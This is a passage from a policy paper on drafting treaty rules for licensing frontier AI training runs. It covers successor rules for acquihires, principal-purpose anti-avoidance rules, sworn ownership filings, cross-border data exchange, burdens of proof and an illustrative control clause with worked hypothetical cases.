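| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | The founder, the president, many engineers and a non-exclusive chip-technology licence | A company offering computing services |

In the United States, a buyer must notify competition authorities of large purchases of voting shares or assets. Hiring staff is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't count as one. Mintz (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, sees no single rule for when a deal for talent becomes a reportable acquisition. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) notes that American authorities can challenge a deal even when nobody had to report it. The UK went further and treated Microsoft's hiring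 of the Inflection team as a merger.

Windsurf was split between two buyers. After OpenAI's talks to buy the company for $3 billion failed, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license its technology and hire some of its staff. Three days later a rival, Cognition, agreed to buy the coding product, the intellectual property and the customer business. If Windsurf had held a licence to train models, a rule that attached to the company would have applied to Cognition, while many of the people who knew how to do the training were at Google.

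The Groq deal may give a court the first chance to decide whether such an arrangement is really an acquisition. National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq’s “It’s Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit* describes a suit that two former engineers filed in October 2026 against Groq's directors, officers and successor company. Nvidia paid $17 billion for the licence and committed $3 billion in its own stock to employees who joined it. The plaintiffs claim that the board sold substantially all of Groq's assets without the shareholder vote that Delaware law requires. They estimate that up to 200 engineers, almost all that Groq had, moved to Nvidia, according to Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces*, which relays a Financial Times report. Groq calls the suit baseless.

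The plaintiffs' own account casts some doubt on the idea that the company left behind was an empty shell. They say that Groq approached 36 possible buyers for what remained and received no compelling offer, yet investors soon valued the successor company at $3.5 billion. Some of that value may reflect expectations about the future, but a regulator shouldn't assume that the remaining company is harmless.

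Meta's deal with Scale AI was different because it included a 49 percent stake. The senators write that Google, Scale's largest customer, and many others cut ties because they regarded Scale as effectively part of Meta. These customers had confidential data to protect, and they left even though Meta owned less than half of Scale.

### Wording for successors

A licensing agreement needs a successor rule, so that a developer can't leave its caps and open investigations with an abandoned company. It could provide that a person becomes a developer's successor for a particular model if, within twelve months, that person:

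- takes on at least a third of the people who designed and ran the model's training, and
- obtains its weights or unpublished training methods, by licence or any other means.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection would meet both conditions. Character.AI and Adept are harder to classify because only some researchers moved, and the answer depends on how many of those had trained models. The fraction should therefore refer to the training team, not the whole payroll, which includes sales staff and lawyers. The Scale deal would probably fall outside the rule, so the ownership and control tests would have to address it. The words "any other means" are needed to cover Tarn's researchers, who might leave with a copy of the weights and no licence.

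Cognition would also fall outside the rule, because it didn't hire the research team that went to Google. A separate rule should make anyone who receives a covered model's weights responsible for guarding them, regardless of who trained the model.

The successor should take over the limits and inspections attached to the model, while the old company stays liable for its past breaches. Otherwise the old company's owners could sell the team, distribute the money and leave nobody to pay a fine. Individual researchers should not carry duties with them when they change jobs, and a firm that hires two or three people from a rival should not count as its successor.

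A buyer could still hire 30 percent of the team and stop. Counting later hires within the twelve months, including those by the buyer's affiliates, would help, but buyers would still have a reason to stay under any fraction the rule sets.

### Rules about purpose

Many tax treaties have a general rule against arrangements that technically comply with their terms. Since 2017 many countries have adopted this rule, the principal purpose test, which came out of an OECD project against tax avoidance. A company loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement, unless the company shows that granting the benefit fits the treaty's object and purpose. The usual target is a shell company set up in a country only because that country has a favourable treaty.

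A multilateral convention has added the test to well over a thousand treaties, but there is little evidence of how it is used. The OECD's peer reviews examine whether countries have adopted protections against treaty abuse and provide little information about how often tax officials invoke them. Courts have decided few cases. In August 2025, a tax tribunal in Mumbai rejected the Indian authorities' attempt to use the test against Irish aircraft-leasing companies. The test may still be useful despite the small number of judgments, because advisers may talk clients out of structures that would fail it.

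Critics complain that the principal purpose test is too vague to plan around. A purpose need only be one of the principal ones, and officials need only reasonably conclude that it was, without proving what the company intended. The OECD itself suggests that countries might require senior officials to approve each use. The United States has not joined the convention and relies mainly on detailed tests of who owns a company and where it does business.

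Other fields have similar rules that directly prohibit splitting. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates the largest online platforms. Its Article 13, which Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair* reproduces, forbids a platform company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get under the size thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a company that does so as a regulated firm, and it can demand information as soon as it suspects a split.

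American merger law has a comparable rule, which the senators quote in their letter. Officials must disregard any device that a company uses to avoid its filing duty and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The rule was in force throughout the licence-and-hire deals but evidently didn't deter them. The Justice Department has been examining whether Google structured the Character.AI deal to avoid review. It opened a similar inquiry into Nvidia soon after the Groq announcement, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Neither inquiry had produced a public finding by October 2026, and an AI developer could complete several training runs in the time these inquiries have taken.

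A purpose rule is therefore better as a backstop than as the main defence. Aggregation covers Tarn's three $400 million subsidiaries and its four-way training run whether Tarn divided itself to avoid a licence or for accounting reasons, so neither case requires an inquiry into motive. The purpose rule would cover cases such as a buyer that stops at 30 percent of a team. To limit the rule's vagueness, the treaty could include worked examples and require a panel from several parties to approve each use. A company that had honestly disclosed its structure but guessed wrong about whether the rule applied could be required to apply for a licence without being fined.

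## Proving control and writing the clause

A regulator can add up the computing power of Tarn's companies only if it knows which companies Tarn controls. Tarn already knows, so the easiest first step is to require it to list them in writing, with penalties for lying. The regulator should then check the list against records that Tarn didn't write.

### What an applicant would file

The main document would be a sworn ownership chart covering every company and trust between the people at the top and the companies that train models, employ researchers or hold chips. Each link should show the share of capital, the share of votes, any right to appoint directors, and whether the holder is a nominee. The shareholder agreements and the largest loan and chip contracts should be attached, because they may contain veto rights that the chart would not show.

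New York could ask for most of this under its existing law. The section on ownership filings in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lets the responsible office prescribe the form and require further information. The developer must name three contacts, but they only have to receive inquiries, and nobody has to vouch for the filing's contents. A named director who had to swear to the chart and could be fined personally would have a reason to check it.

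The treaty should set a deadline in days for reporting changes in ownership or control. New York requires a new filing after a material change but doesn't specify how soon. Open Ownership (2021), a group that promotes ownership registers, commented on a draft FATF standard that suggested about a month. That is too long for AI, because much of a training run could take place in that time. Developers could instead seek consent before a planned change, as nuclear licensees must, and report unplanned ones, such as a founder's death, within five working days.

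The authority would then compare the chart with company registers, stock exchange filings and records of pledged assets. A match with a register proves little if the same lawyer filed both the chart and the register entry, and registers contain many errors. Records of pledges and loans are more useful because creditors have their own reasons to keep them accurate.

Company names are unreliable identifiers too, since companies change them and translate them differently. The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, identifies a company worldwide. Its public record can also name the company's direct and ultimate parents, but it uses the accounting definition of a parent, so it wouldn't show that two companies have the same individual owner. Many companies don't have a code, and many that do fail to renew it. A treaty could require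 a current code for every company on the chart.

### Learning from other states

Tax authorities already exchange information about foreign owners. Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, a bank identifies customers who are tax resident abroad. If a customer is a company that earns mainly interest, dividends or similar income, the bank must also identify the people who control it. The bank reports balances and income to its own tax authority, which sends the data each year to the authority where the customer or controller is tax resident. OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) reports 116 participating jurisdictions and, for 2024, automatic exchanges covering 171 million accounts that held almost €13 trillion.

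In an AI version, data centre operators would do the banks' job. When a customer rented more than a set amount of computing power, the operator would identify the customer's controllers and tell the local regulator, which would tell the controllers' home state. If the woman who controls Tarn rented chips in Cedar through a shell company, Dorn's regulator would hear about it without having to ask.

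The tax system is weakest on accounts held by companies and other entities, which is where an AI regulator would need it most. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) found that, in data from 16 countries, entities held only 3 percent of reported accounts on average, but 48 percent of the money. Tax authorities had much more difficulty with these accounts than with those of individuals. The table pairs the main gaps with possible remedies for AI.

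| Gap in the tax exchange | Evidence from Boas and colleagues | Possible remedy in an AI exchange |
|---|---|---|
| No owner given | Owner details were available for 60% of accounts held through passive companies in Denmark, and 59% in the UK | Operators refuse large rentals until the customer names its controllers |
| Companies hard to match | Germany matched 82% of all accounts to its taxpayers, but 39% of those held by entities | One identifier for each company |
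| Double counting | Correcting for joint owners cut one Danish total by 41% | One identifier for each chip cluster and rental |
| Countries outside the system | Some money moved to non-participants, notably the United States | Limits on chip sales to states that don't share data |
| Late data | Norway made limited use of the data before 2022, partly because it arrived too late | Reports within days of a large rental |

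The bank also identifies a company's controllers only if the company counts as passive. A chip-rental firm with real customers might count as active, so an AI rule should require operators to identify the controllers of every large customer.

Formal participation doesn't guarantee useful data. The OECD's tax transparency forum has reviewed the performance of 108 jurisdictions and found 68 on track, 19 partially compliant and 21 non-compliant. Outsiders can't easily check the results either. Boas and colleagues asked 34 countries for totals, and 19 refused or didn't reply. A treaty should require states to publish totals, which would not expose any one company's data.

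These systems also take years to start. Governments endorsed the bank standard in 2013 and began exchanging data in 2017. The OECD finished its equivalent for cryptoassets in 2023, and the first exchanges are due in 2027. For foreign real estate, Mondaq's *OECD To Extend Automatic Exchange Of Information On Overseas Real Estate* reports that 26 jurisdictions plan to begin in 2029. That exchange could help identify who owns a data centre, but the United States, Singapore and Malaysia are not among the 26.

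An AI agreement would therefore have to begin with regulators requesting information from each other. Tax authorities asked each other about at least 32,000 taxpayers in 2024. Ireland received 2,802 requests in 2025 and made 524, according to Mondaq's *Irish Revenue Commissioners Annual Report 2025*. Requests suit a regulator with a few dozen licensed developers, because it knows which companies to ask about, but automatic reports are needed for companies that no regulator has heard of.

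Large multinationals also file a single country-by-country report on the whole group's revenue, profit and taxes, which tax authorities then exchange. The latest annual review of this system covered 142 jurisdictions, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). Tarn could likewise file its chart once, with its lead sponsor, which would send it to the other states involved.

States that refuse to cooperate need to face consequences. The European Union keeps a blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, and payments to companies there can bring extra reporting duties. A&O Shearman's *EU Tax Blacklist (October 2026)* (2026) reports that Vietnam left the list in October 2026 after eight months and Panama after more than six years, both following tax reforms. Panama's case suggests that reporting duties alone can be a weak incentive. Access to advanced chips would probably matter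 more to a state with an AI industry.

### Who has to prove what

If the facts are still unclear after these checks, the law must decide who has the burden of proof. If the regulator has to prove control, a company benefits from keeping poor records. A presumption of control, like the Federal Reserve's for banks, requires the company to disprove control instead.

The Affiliates Rule instead requires the exporter to investigate ownership. Under Red Flag 29 in the rule's compliance guidance, an exporter that knows a restricted company owns part of its customer must find out how much. If it can't, it must apply for a licence or identify an exception that applies. The application must name the restricted owner, describe the exporter's inquiries and explain why they failed, according to the Federal Register. While the share is unknown, the strictest restrictions that apply to the restricted owner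 also apply to the customer.

Suppose a restricted company owns somewhere between 30 and 60 percent of Wick, and Wick won't give the exact figure. A chip seller would have to treat Wick as restricted unless the seller confirmed that the stake was below 50 percent or got a licence. If the Bureau found while reviewing a licence application that the stake was below 50 percent, it would return the application and note that no licence was needed.

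Because the exporter's duty begins with knowledge, a seller might avoid asking about ownership. The Bureau deals with this by making exporters strictly liable. A seller who ships to a majority-owned affiliate breaks the rule even if it didn't know about the ownership, although knowledge affects the penalty. There is little evidence of how well this works because the Bureau suspended the rule so soon.

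A weakness of Red Flag 29 is that the exporter can't compel its customer to produce a shareholder agreement and can only refuse the sale. The duty also depends on ownership, not control, as National Law Review notes.

An AI agreement could use both methods. The developer holds the documents, so it should have to disprove control. Data centre operators and chip sellers should have a duty like Red Flag 29 for customers that have never applied for a licence. They should be able to satisfy it by checking that the regulator has accepted the customer's chart, so that each supplier doesn't have to repeat the same inquiry.

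### Costs and trade secrets

The forms take little time to complete. The Bureau estimated that the Affiliates Rule would lead to 245 extra licence applications, taking 29.4 minutes each, and 35 appeals, taking 15 hours each. That comes to about 645 hours a year across all companies, not counting the research into ownership. New York will also charge large developers for running its disclosure system, a small burden for firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

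A presumption can be unfair to an honest company that can't get an answer from a shareholder. If a fund owns 12 percent of Wick and refuses to name its investors, Wick could show that it had asked, and the regulator could issue a temporary licence with a lower cap while it pursued the fund. If the refusal blocked the licence entirely, the fund would gain a veto over it that it had never negotiated.

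The risk of exposing trade secrets is a stronger objection to the whole scheme. Ownership percentages are rarely secret, but a chip contract shows prices, quantities and delivery dates. A rival could use these to estimate when the developer's next model will be ready. The regulator receiving the contract may also belong to a state that owns a competing laboratory.

Switzerland has approved 57 jurisdictions as potential partners for exchanging cryptoasset data from 2028, but will check each one's confidentiality and data security before sending anything, according to The Block's *Switzerland approves 57 jurisdictions for crypto data exchange from 2028* (2026). An AI agreement could let a state withhold files from a partner that failed such a check, provided a neutral body did the checking. Otherwise "inadequate security" would become an easy excuse for not cooperating.

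Sharing less would also help. Other parties could receive the chart and a summary of the control rights, while the contracts stayed with the licensing state. If another party disputed a finding, independent reviewers could read the contracts there without taking copies. This would slow down a dispute, but the delay is reasonable if it keeps chip contracts out of thirty government databases.

### When states disagree

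Alder might find that Tarn doesn't control Wick while Birch is sure it does. Existing regimes offer four ways to settle such a question.

The licensing state could decide alone, as the host state does under the EU's new investment screening regulation after considering other governments' comments. This is quick and leaves the decision to the officials who have seen the documents, but it is also the option most open to favouritism towards a state's own industry.

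The two states could consult. Under tax treaties, authorities that disagree about a company's tax can negotiate through a mutual agreement procedure. Ireland completed 54 such cases in 2025, but 73 new ones began, so its backlog grew. Consultation would resolve many honest misunderstandings, but it would do little when one state gains from delay.

A technical panel could examine the evidence of control. At the International Seabed Authority, specialists on the Legal and Technical Commission review applications for contracts. If the Commission recommends approval, the Authority's Council must approve the application unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. A panel for an AI treaty would need stronger powers of inquiry, because the Authority has generally accepted a sponsoring state's word on who controls an applicant.

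Arbitrators can also decide who controls a company. In *Vacuum Salt v Ghana* (1994), a Ghanaian salt producer could bring its claim before an international investment tribunal only if it was under foreign control. It argued that a Greek shareholder with 20 percent controlled it. The arbitrators examined what he did at the company, found his role technical rather than managerial, and refused to hear the case. An AI agreement would need this kind of inquiry, but the one in *Vacuum Salt* took well over a year.

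The best arrangement would combine them. The licensing state would decide first and give written reasons. Other parties would have 30 days to object, the states would then consult for 30 days, and a panel without members from the states involved would rule within another 60 days. Arbitration would then be available only for disputes over what the clause means. During those four months, the two companies would count as one developer for any new training run. A state could object just to delay a competitor, so the panel should be able to dismiss a weak objection within days and charge the costs to the state that made it.

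### An illustrative clause

The wording below is the author's own illustration. It comes from no existing agreement, and its figures are starting points for negotiation.

> 1. A person must hold a licence before it carries out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or has one carried out for it. A person that only rents out computing power does not carry out a run.

Part 1 applies before a firm has any revenue or product, so it covers a start-up that has rich investors but no customers. It also covers a firm that hires a contractor to do the training.

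> 2. The developer is that person and its affiliates, except affiliates that take no part in training models or in directing or paying for the training. One person is an affiliate of another if either controls the other or a third person controls both. A person may be a human being, a company, a trust or a public body. Control is the present power, by any means and whether or not it is used, to make a company train a model or to decide how it does so. A power only to stop training is not control.

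Unlicensed subsidiaries fail under this part. So do sister companies linked only by having the same human owner, which accounting and tax rules do not cover. "By any means" covers control by contract. The word "present" avoids the difficulty English courts had with a president who could take over any company if he chose. The last sentence of the clause protects a charity that holds a safety veto.

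> 3. The parties shall presume that a person controls a company if the person holds at least 50 percent of its shares or votes. They shall count a stake held through another company if the person holds at least 50 percent of that company, and shall add the stakes of persons acting in concert. They shall keep counting a stake for two years after it falls below 50 percent. Owning a company jointly does not by itself make its owners affiliates of each other.

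This gives lawyers a fixed figure for ordinary cases. It prevents a developer from avoiding the test by selling a small stake in a subsidiary the week before a training run, and it keeps two rivals with a joint venture from being counted as one developer.

> 4. The parties shall presume that a person controls a company, whatever the person's stake, if that person can appoint or remove the chief executive or at least half of the board, or gave another person the money for a controlling stake other than by an ordinary commercial loan. They shall also presume control if the person and its affiliates have at least two of these ties to the company: (a) a veto over the budget or the choice of chief executive; (b) the right to appoint a quarter of the board; (c) the ability to cut off computing power or finance that the company cannot readily replace, except for non-payment; (d) staff who plan or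 run the company's model training. The company may disprove a presumption under part 3 or 4. If the evidence is missing, the presumption stands.

Holding only a 24.9 percent stake or a 1 percent golden share no longer guarantees that a company will be treated as separate from a developer. This part of the clause requires two ties because a single tie is often innocent. On the public record, Google has at most one of the listed ties to Anthropic, the supply of computing power, so the two would stay separate. Access to model weights is deliberately left off the list because it could cause competing laboratories with a shared investor to be treated as one developer.

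> 5. If affiliates, or persons who jointly decide how to train a model, use computing power for that model, the parties shall count all of it as one run. The parties shall count all of a developer's runs against one allowance. If one state owns several laboratories, the parties shall treat those laboratories as affiliates for this part only, unless the state shows that different people approve each laboratory's budget and training.

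Four companies that each did a quarter of a training run would need a licence. The wording on joint decisions covers partners with no common owner, and the rule on state laboratories stops a government from claiming a separate allowance for each of its laboratories.

> 6. The developer shall name every human being who controls it, everyone who holds at least 5 percent or did so in the past five years, everyone for whom a nominee acts, and everyone with a right listed in part 4 or access to unreleased weights. If nobody controls it, it shall certify this. A named director shall swear to the filing, answer personally for false statements, and report changes within five working days.

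When the search finds no owner, FATF's fallback is to record the chief executive. Part 6 replaces this with a sworn statement that nobody controls the company.

> 7. An investor is not an affiliate if it holds under 15 percent across all the funds it manages, appoints no director, has no tie listed in part 4, and sees no confidential technical information. Such an investor does not act in concert with others merely by voting.

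Without this exception, an index-fund manager that voted the same way as other shareholders at four laboratories might link all four. The developer must still name a manager that holds 5 percent.

> 8. If avoiding this clause is one of the main purposes of an arrangement, the parties shall apply the clause as though the arrangement did not exist.

Part 8 covers avoidance schemes that nobody has thought of yet. Like the principal purpose rule in tax treaties, it is vague enough that each use needs a panel's approval. Covering a transfer of staff and model weights to an unrelated company would require the separate successor rule.

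### Three test cases

Sable is a shell company in Alder whose only shareholder is a retired schoolteacher. A founder barred from the industry gave him $40 million, and he follows her instructions. Sable plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, for which it needs a licence under part 1. Part 4 presumes that the founder controls Sable, and part 6 requires the schoolteacher to disclose that he is her nominee. If Sable applied, an official would surely ask how he got $40 million. But a nominee would more likely rent chips without applying, and detection would then depend on the data centre operator. If operators identified owners only at the rate found in the Danish and British bank data, about four in ten shells would go undetected.

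Tarn Holdings owns 19.9 percent of Wick, can veto its budget and its choice of chief executive, and appoints one of its seven directors. This counts as only one tie, because one director in seven is less than a quarter, so control is not presumed. A regulator could still try to prove control under part 2, but it would bear the burden of proof. If Tarn Compute, an affiliate, also rents Wick nearly all its chips and can suspend the contract at will, Wick has to disprove control, because affiliates' ties count together and there are now two. Minutes showing that Tarn accepted the board's first candidate for chief executive and never connected the chips to Wick's plans would probably be enough. Wick would probably lose if Tarn had rejected three candidates until Tarn's own head of research got the job. The clause can't settle such cases in advance, and a company that accepts both ties should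 expect an inquiry.

A ministry in Birch owns two laboratories and a railway. Each laboratory supplies 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model, so under part 5 these count as one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the laboratories need a licence. If they were training separate models, neither run would need a licence, but both would count against a single allowance. The railway is not covered because it has no part in training. A breach by one laboratory wouldn't lead to the other's suspension unless the two were affiliates on some ground besides state ownership.

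Birch might argue that the laboratories are independent. Because Birch owns them, licenses them and holds the evidence, the panel from other states would have to judge the claim. If Birch withheld its files as secret, the presumption would stand, and the laboratories would share an allowance but could keep working. A government might accept a consequence that mild. A military laboratory that Birch never declared would escape all eight parts, and other states would have to find it through its chips and electricity use.
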